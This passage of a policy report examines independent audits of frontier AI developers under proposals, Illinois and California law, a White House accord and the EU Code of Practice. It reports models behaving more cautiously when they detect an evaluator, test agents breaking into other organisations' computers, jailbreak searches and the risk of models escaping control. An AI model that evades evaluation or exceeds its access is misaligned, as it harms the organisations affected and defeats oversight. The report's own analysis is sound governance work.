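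Each conclusion would also apply only under stated conditions, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards, and would lapse if those changed. The auditor might review governance once or twice a year, look again after each major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for smaller changes in between. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public website that lists each developer's auditor and its latest conclusions, so customers could see when an audit no longer applied.

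The proposed PCAOB-like body would be a non-profit. It could fine auditors as well as revoke their accreditation, and could pay higher salaries than the government to compete with AI companies for staff. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access, much as engineers re-measured factory smoke in Gujarat.

The proposal also includes three safeguards to keep any one government or industry from controlling this body: varied sources of money, a board with many members from outside AI and auditing, and letting several governments appoint and remove board members. Sharing the power of appointment and removal would protect the body from what happened to the PCAOB, whose members a single US agency could replace. But the US government might well refuse to give other countries a say over who inspects American companies' most sensitive work.

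The authors are less definite about who should pay. They think that AAL-3 auditors must not take fees from the developer, and they want progress on alternatives for all audits by the end of 2026. Their options include a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or by large customers in regulated industries. They recommend none of these outright, because there is little evidence on how well the options work.

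The paper argues that insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk and so wants an accurate audit. This argument applies only to harm the insurer has agreed to cover. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and no insurer would cover the full cost of a catastrophe. Two of the paper's authors also work for the AI Underwriting Company, which helps fund AVERI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A public fund or a levy would avoid the problem of uninsured harm, and Gujarat's experiment is some evidence that a central fund can work as part of a wider reform.

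A new source of funding for auditors wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. With so few frontier developers, a specialist AI auditor could easily get a larger share than that from one of them. Many AI experts also own shares in their former employers. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the developer, but would let other members of the team keep theirs if they disclosed them.

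### The developers' narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum envisions a more limited role for outsiders. Its report covers assessments that confirm a developer's own tests, apply different methods to the same question, or supply expertise the developer lacks. It leaves out broader auditing and checks of legal compliance. Developers would bring in outsiders "where appropriate" and give them only the minimum information necessary, while protecting training data and model weights.

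Giving outsiders access to a model's weights calls for caution, because each of them is another person a spy could bribe or hack. The Forum also points out that few organisations can do this work both rigorously and securely.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already let outsiders see secrets under controlled conditions, for instance before a merger. An auditor could work on the developer's premises or on a monitored laptop, and the developer could divide the most sensitive information among several people. Software may eventually let an auditor test a model without seeing its details or revealing the tests to the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

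The Forum's approach may be enough for a claim about one model, such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen. It wouldn't work for the claim in the example above. An assessor who sees only the models and documents the developer selects can't tell whether a model is missing from the list or a riskier system is running elsewhere in the company.

### Auditing before there are standards

Critics object that auditors have no agreed definition of a safe developer to audit against. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors also lack a standard for what counts as a rigorous audit. Two honest auditors could examine the same company and disagree because one expected more than the other.

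Laws don't necessarily give auditors a standard they can apply. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted for the US Congress in July, would define an acceptable level of protection against catastrophe based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test may suit legislators, but auditors have no accepted way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

Many useful checks don't need an agreed standard of safety. An auditor can check a developer's claims against the facts, for example that it tested a model before using it or that customers get the version it described. Such checks would also pressure developers to keep their promises, though a developer could respond by promising less.

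Standards can also start with minimum requirements. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, published a minimum standard for safeguards in July 2026, based on attacks that were already public. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI looked for "universal jailbreaks", meaning methods that get a model to answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200. FAR.AI stresses that passing doesn't make a model secure, but even this minimum standard separated companies that had dealt with known attacks from those that hadn't.

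Someone still has to turn such tests into requirements. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. These systems worked less well if they lacked clear requirements, a capable institution, ways to enforce compliance, or ways to verify it, which is the only one of the four that auditing supplies.

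The study describes three ways to set security requirements for AI developers. Congress could impose them by law, the government could buy only from developers that meet them, or the industry could certify its own members. According to the study, a law would probably set the strictest requirements and impose the greatest costs, while industry certification is likely to have weaker rules to persuade companies to join. Audits can't replace standards, as the objection says, but that isn't a reason to put off the checks auditors can already do.

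### Unreliable tests

Another objection is that an auditor can't vouch for a model if the tests are unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to get results that apply much beyond the settings in which you tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole systems because looking only at single models can be misleading, but whole systems are also harder to measure.

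Models may also change their behaviour depending on who is asking. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the user. Krywko reports that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effect was small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so the auditor gets less warning.

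Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that samples of ordinary use won't help anticipate problems that haven't occurred yet. Both are probably right, so an auditor should use tests to look for new dangers and real usage logs to check whether the model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does in tests. An auditor inside the company can get those logs, which aren't available to ordinary outside testers.

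Tests still provide some useful evidence. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Much of an audit doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test. For example, an auditor can establish who is allowed to waive a failed test, or whether engineers have put the model's weights on an unprotected server. When the tests are weak, the auditor should say so and give less assurance about what the model can do.

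### Box-ticking

Audits can also become a routine of filling in forms without looking for danger. Once a company knows exactly how the auditor will measure it, its staff have a reason to improve the measured results and neglect the risk. PwC's checks of controls that Facebook had chosen itself had a similar weakness. More paperwork doesn't solve the problem. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

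Brundage and colleagues share this worry. They would fix the goals of an audit but let auditors choose and change their methods. Auditors would keep some of their tests secret, and developers would promise not to train models on them. Auditors would also write down what counts as a pass before seeing the results, so that they can't loosen the standard afterwards. They would attack safeguards the way hackers do, instead of only confirming that they exist.

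Flexible methods make a lenient auditor more valuable to the developer and harder to catch, so they strengthen the case for assigning auditors and back-checking their work, as Gujarat did.

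## Audit rules in Illinois, California and Washington

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Two California laws from September 2026 regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to hire one. The federal government has so far obtained only a voluntary promise from six companies. None of these arrangements entitles a government to read the auditor's full report.

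### Which companies and risks Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue doesn't need an audit, although it must still publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents.

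The Act covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

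This is much narrower than the list of risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine. For example, an Illinois auditor could ignore a chatbot that makes its users dependent on it. The rule on cyberattacks also seems to leave out a billion-dollar attack in which criminals closely direct a model throughout, because people were supervising the model.

### What the Illinois auditor must check

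A large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Section 10 mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment.

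The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend any improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them real power. The auditor must describe its methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

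The Illinois audit therefore covers a developer's controls and promises. The Act sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a developer that promised only to test its models "as appropriate" could pass after very little testing. PwC's assessments of Facebook had the same problem because Facebook had chosen the criteria.

Section 10 does give auditors one way to go further, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A determined auditor might rerun some of a developer's tests to check whether its published results were true, but a less determined one could just ask the managers whether they had believed what they wrote.

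The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the Act does not expressly require the auditor to check whether the developer reported them. This looks like an oversight, because the Act lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead of the Illinois ones only if the federal rules include audits of incident reporting.

Developers must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever they have published under the Act. An auditor looking for models missing from a developer's list would need the developer's computing and usage records, but the developer might argue that those aren't "reasonably necessary". The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, and can restrict taking notes or keeping copies. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave the auditor without the working papers that anyone checking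 the audit later would need.

### Who gets the full report

Only the developer is sure to get the full report. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. Officials can also ask for access to the report, but the Act specifies that they get it "with redactions".

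The developer decides what to redact, and may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. Officials could argue that fewer redactions are necessary when the reader is a civil servant instead of the public. But the Act doesn't provide for a separate version for officials, or for an arbitrator like the one Brundage and colleagues want.

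Another clause exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General. This protects the report if officials obtain it, perhaps during a lawsuit, but doesn't entitle them to it.

Illinois requires large developers to send the agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months. Only staff who need to know may read it. Officials therefore receive the developer's own account of some of its most sensitive risks, but not the auditor's. Unlike a British bank auditor, an Illinois auditor has no duty under the Act to report a serious problem to officials, and the developer could bind the auditor to confidentiality.

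### Independence and penalties in Illinois

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists.

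Illinois left out several protections that Congress added after Enron. The audit section of the Act does not limit how long one person can lead audits of the same company, require independent directors to hire the auditor, or list consulting services that the auditor may not sell. It doesn't create anything like the PCAOB to inspect the audits.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, a late draft, violations include failing to have an audit and failing to follow one's own framework. A critical audit could therefore lead to a lawsuit, but that risk also gives developers a reason to keep the promises in their frameworks vague.

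The maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must be audited. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more in fines than an AAL-2 audit would have cost. Most developers will presumably comply anyway, to avoid bad publicity and the higher fines that could follow, but the first-violation fine gives them little extra reason to.

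The draft's funding rule is more promising. Large developers must file an annual disclosure statement with the agency and share the cost of administering the Act. Illinois could use a similar levy to pay the auditors, so that developers would not pay them directly.

### What developers already report without an audit

California and New York passed similar laws before Illinois, but neither law requires an audit. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed. The Illinois Act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send state officials reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of how they assess the risks of internal deployment.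 California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while Illinois gives them 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the thinking behind the law as a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The government's side of the bargain is still weak, and the report concludes that California will need a stronger group of organisations able to evaluate AI.

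Officials also hear only about incidents that meet the legal definition. In Illinois, a model's escape from control counts if it kills or injures someone, causes catastrophic harm, or involves the model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, so a developer might not have to report a similar break-in under the Illinois definition.

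### California's register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and it applies to all kinds of AI. A test that only measures whether a model can help make a pathogen may fall outside the law. The audits that Illinois requires may also fall outside it if "state law" means only California law, which seems likely.

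Registration is easy. An auditor submits its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and the standards and procedures it uses. It doesn't have to pass an exam. The agency must state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement.

The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. Registered auditors may not audit a company if they have a financial, business or other relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, although a reasonable audit fee doesn't count. They may not evaluate systems that they helped to design or run, which would have ruled out much of Andersen's work for Enron. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject at the company within the past year.

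Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating with the developer as soon as the audit ends. This is a serious weakness because AI developers pay so well.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, but doesn't require anyone to send it to the state or publish it. The report has to describe the audit's limits, including any important evidence or system that the auditor couldn't see. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. This retention rule is better than the Illinois one because someone could investigate the audit long afterwards.

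Under AB 1405, anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the Attorney General. The bill doesn't provide for routine inspections. The agency refers violations by licensed accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates them. Accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the law's rules on independence and reports, which should make it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the market.

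### Verification organisations and lawsuits

SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show the Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider the auditor's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also decide how to suspend organisations for faults such as misleading reports, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. These organisations may take payment from the companies they assess, provided it doesn't depend on the result.

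These organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and on any changes to their funding or governance that might affect their independence. Officials won't learn from these reports what the organisations found at any particular developer.

SB 813 states that it does not require any company to be audited. A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier version that provided for a state AI safety commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators later removed both provisions.

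The law gives companies one possible reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit was done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This incentive matters more now that California's Attorney General has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

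However, the law doesn't specify whether an audit should help the developer or the person suing it. An injured person could cite an audit report that warned of the fault and argue that the developer ignored it. A developer with something to hide could avoid creating that evidence by never ordering an audit. The incentive to order one is therefore weakest for the developers that most need auditing.

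### The governor's order and his experts' advice

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations eight months before the legal deadline and finish the main work on the register 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

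| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The Illinois Act takes effect |
| 1 May 2027 | California publishes its criteria for verification organisations |
| 1 December 2027 | California completes the main work on its register of auditors |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers in Illinois need a safety framework and an annual audit |
| 1 January 2029 | Only registered auditors may do covered audits in California |

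The order also asked for advice on stronger measures, including auditors stationed in developers' offices and an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous models. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out. He published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on them, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

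The group recommended that California require audits. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test and verify companies' work from training to deployment. That would fix the main weakness of the Illinois Act, which lets developers write most of the standard themselves.

Under the other recommendations on auditors, reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California would license verification organisations and could revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or lacked expertise. It would also consider having officials assign auditors instead of letting developers hire their own. Gujarat's experiment supports this idea, though California has far fewer auditors and developers to match.

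A surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing service. This seems a poor choice of tax because it would make thorough audits more expensive, and the money would not go toward auditing. A levy based on a developer's revenue or computing power could raise the same amount without giving developers a reason to choose cheaper audits.

The group would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees. Officials could limit the use of AI to design more AI, and could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. These powers would give officials a stronger response to a bad audit than a small fine, but they would need enough expertise to know when a shutdown was justified.

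None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any that pass.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, whereas the law requires listed companies to have similar arrangements for their accounts.

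A developer that signed could therefore hire a lenient auditor, or stop hiring one, without breaking any law. The accord also gives officials no legal right to see an audit report, so the company's own board would decide how to respond to any bad finding. According to Gizmodo, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he should know how much financial auditing relies on legal powers that the accord lacks.

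OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, according to Reuters. A federal law could replace the Illinois audit for companies that chose to follow it, if the audits it required were about as strict or stricter. Newsom has defended California's plans as a way to make up for the lack of federal rules.

### Missing standards and scarce auditors

Business groups argue that these laws have come too early. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field has no objective standards or professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a register would encourage audits of inconsistent or doubtful quality, according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, called it "a good first step". He replied that businesses could not work without audited accounts and that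 registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

AB 1405 partly supports Bennett's point, because it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase borrowed from accounting, where such standards exist. The history of financial auditing supports the Coalition's view that audits can begin before the rules are finished, but Andersen's work for Enron supports Bennett's worry about audit quality.

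SB 813 is a more direct answer, because it requires the agency to convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to identify standards. Supporters of the bill, which the group Fathom sponsored, presented it as a way to stop relying only on developers to judge their own safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The developers' engineers will know a great deal that officials don't, but they will also have an interest in standards that their employers already meet.

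There is less evidence on whether enough qualified auditors exist. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reported. His remark suggests that even a well-known evaluator depends on the goodwill of a few developers, but it doesn't show how many other organisations could do the work.

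Whether there are enough auditors probably depends on the kind of audit. Illinois needs few audits a year because there are only about half a dozen large developers, and much of the work is comparing documents and decisions with a written framework. Accounting firms could do that with some specialist help. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or trace unexplained computing through a developer's records. If California required that kind of audit and assigned the auditors itself, it might have only two or three to choose from, and would find it hard to revoke the licence of any of them.

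## The European Union: safety reports that go to the AI Office

Most leading AI developers have agreed to send the European Union's AI Office detailed safety reports with almost no redactions, whereas Illinois officials can count on only a redacted copy of an AI audit. The AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers write the reports themselves but have to include the results of outside evaluators' tests. This adds some independent checking, but it isn't an audit of the whole company.

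The legal basis is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

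A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to comply with the EU AI Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

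### What developers send

The safety and security commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) require each signatory to write a safety framework that covers at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the developer defines measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describes the safeguards each level would require. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the company's final approval. Developers choose the levels, as in Illinois, but they have to justify them to a regulator.

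The developer must also send a Model Report by the time it puts a new model on the market. It may redact only what national security laws require. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe partly because it can't run code. That argument would fail if the developer later let the model run code.

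The Model Report includes the results of every evaluation relevant to these risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office can ask for many more. The samples help officials check whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the testing software crashed. Developers must update the report when their safety argument weakens, and generally every six months for their most capable models.

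The reporting schedule has two gaps. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before officials see the test results. A model that the developer uses only internally doesn't need a Model Report at all, although signatories promise to assess risks throughout development.

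The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards. They do not have to get an outsider to attest that the summary is fair, a step that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### The outside evaluators

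Signatories must test their models and also have independent outside evaluators test them. The evaluators need experience with the relevant risk and with testing models. They also need good information security and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see. They don't need a licence, and no oversight body inspects their work.

The developer must give evaluators adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, access to its inner workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests. OpenAI signed the Code, yet SecureBio got only four days with Astra before its release. This seems inconsistent with the Code, unless SecureBio's tests were unusually quick or OpenAI relied on other evaluators who had more time.

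The developer chooses the evaluator and explains the choice to the AI Office, which doesn't have to approve it. An independent evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The Code doesn't specify whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. An evaluator that gets half its income from one developer would presumably fail the test, but someone would first have to find out where its income comes from.

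Developers attach any available reports from outside evaluators to the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. An evaluator can tell the AI Office directly what access it received, but unlike a British bank auditor, it has no duty under the Code to warn officials of a danger. It might be able to use the AI Office's anonymous whistleblower channel, which is open to contractors and others with professional ties to a developer, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). But a developer could probably guess who had reported something that only a three-person team knew.

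Signatories also promise to give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The public may therefore learn more from independent researchers than from the developer's summary.

### When a developer can skip outside evaluation

A developer doesn't need an outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Roughly, this means the new model scores no higher on simple tests, raises no materially different dangers, and has no known feature that would make it riskier. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the Code, including one never evaluated under it, if the developer knows enough about the model and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

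This exemption makes sense for a small, cheap version of an existing model. It shouldn't cover a big advance, but the Code lets developers disregard minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk, and these could add up. A new model can become the reference for the next one once the developer has completed its own full risk assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report. If each model were 3% better than the last, the tenth successor would be 34% better than the original, and the developer might have claimed the exemption every time. The AI Office could object, since signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

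A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and fails to appoint a qualified one. The Code's example of a sufficient search is advertising for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A developer that offered a low fee or too little access might attract no qualified evaluators, and could then use the failed search to justify going without one.

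Developers must justify either exemption in the Model Report, so they can't use one without telling the AI Office. But officials don't approve the exemption in advance, and may not read the justification until after the model is on sale.

### The Commission's own investigators

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from developers. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and it may begin with a "structured dialogue", according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also use Article 92 to investigate a large-scale risk, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

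| | Evaluator under the Code | Expert under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer | The Commission |
| When the work happens | Before release, unless an exemption applies | When answers are insufficient, or to investigate a large-scale risk |
| Basis for access | The developer's promise and a contract | A legal demand, backed by fines |
| Who gets the findings first | Usually the developer | The Commission |

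An expert appointed by the Commission is more independent than the developer's evaluator, but officials have to suspect a problem before appointing one, as with Britain's skilled person reviews. The developer's evaluator can find a danger before the public uses the model. A good system would use both, and government experts would repeat a random sample of the evaluators' tests, as engineers did in Gujarat. Article 92 may not allow such random checks without a specific reason to investigate.

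The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### Article 78 and official secrecy

Article 78 requires the Commission and others who enforce the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Developers send documents through a confidential platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission.

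Samwald and colleagues note that these duties also cover the Model Reports that signatories send. The duties should make developers more willing to share bad news, and they don't stop officials from issuing warnings. But because the public can't read the reports, the system depends heavily on the AI Office's ability to understand them.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, would not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE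 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the Commission asked both companies about the incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

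On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, stricter reporting rules won't be enough, because developers can't report attacks they haven't noticed.

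Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fines or recalls over the incidents.

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official said the Act applies if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the companies' argument succeeds, the Commission could have trouble using the Act against some of the most serious failures inside developers. The signatories' promise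 to manage risks during development would remain, but it is voluntary.

### Too weak or too demanding?

In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The exemptions from outside evaluation make such verification more important.

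In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's drafters defended it as the product of trade-offs and legal constraints. The Act's wording is one such constraint, because Article 55 requires testing but doesn't expressly require outsiders to do it. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that its own tests are enough, though Virkkunen told journalists in November that developers of very capable models are obliged to use outside experts.

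Meta objected in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Defenders can reply that the Code is optional, that small companies may send less detailed reports, and that companies can skip the outside tests for weaker models. Cost doesn't seem to be the main reason companies resist. In March an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger companies can most easily afford the paperwork, but they may have more secrets to protect.

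Critics also doubt that the AI Office has enough technical staff. It can consult a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The European Commission says the office has also invited outside firms to bid for work supporting its safety evaluations, including tests of AI agents. Such help lets a small office run tests it couldn't run alone, but officials still need to decide which claims in a Model Report to question.

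## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

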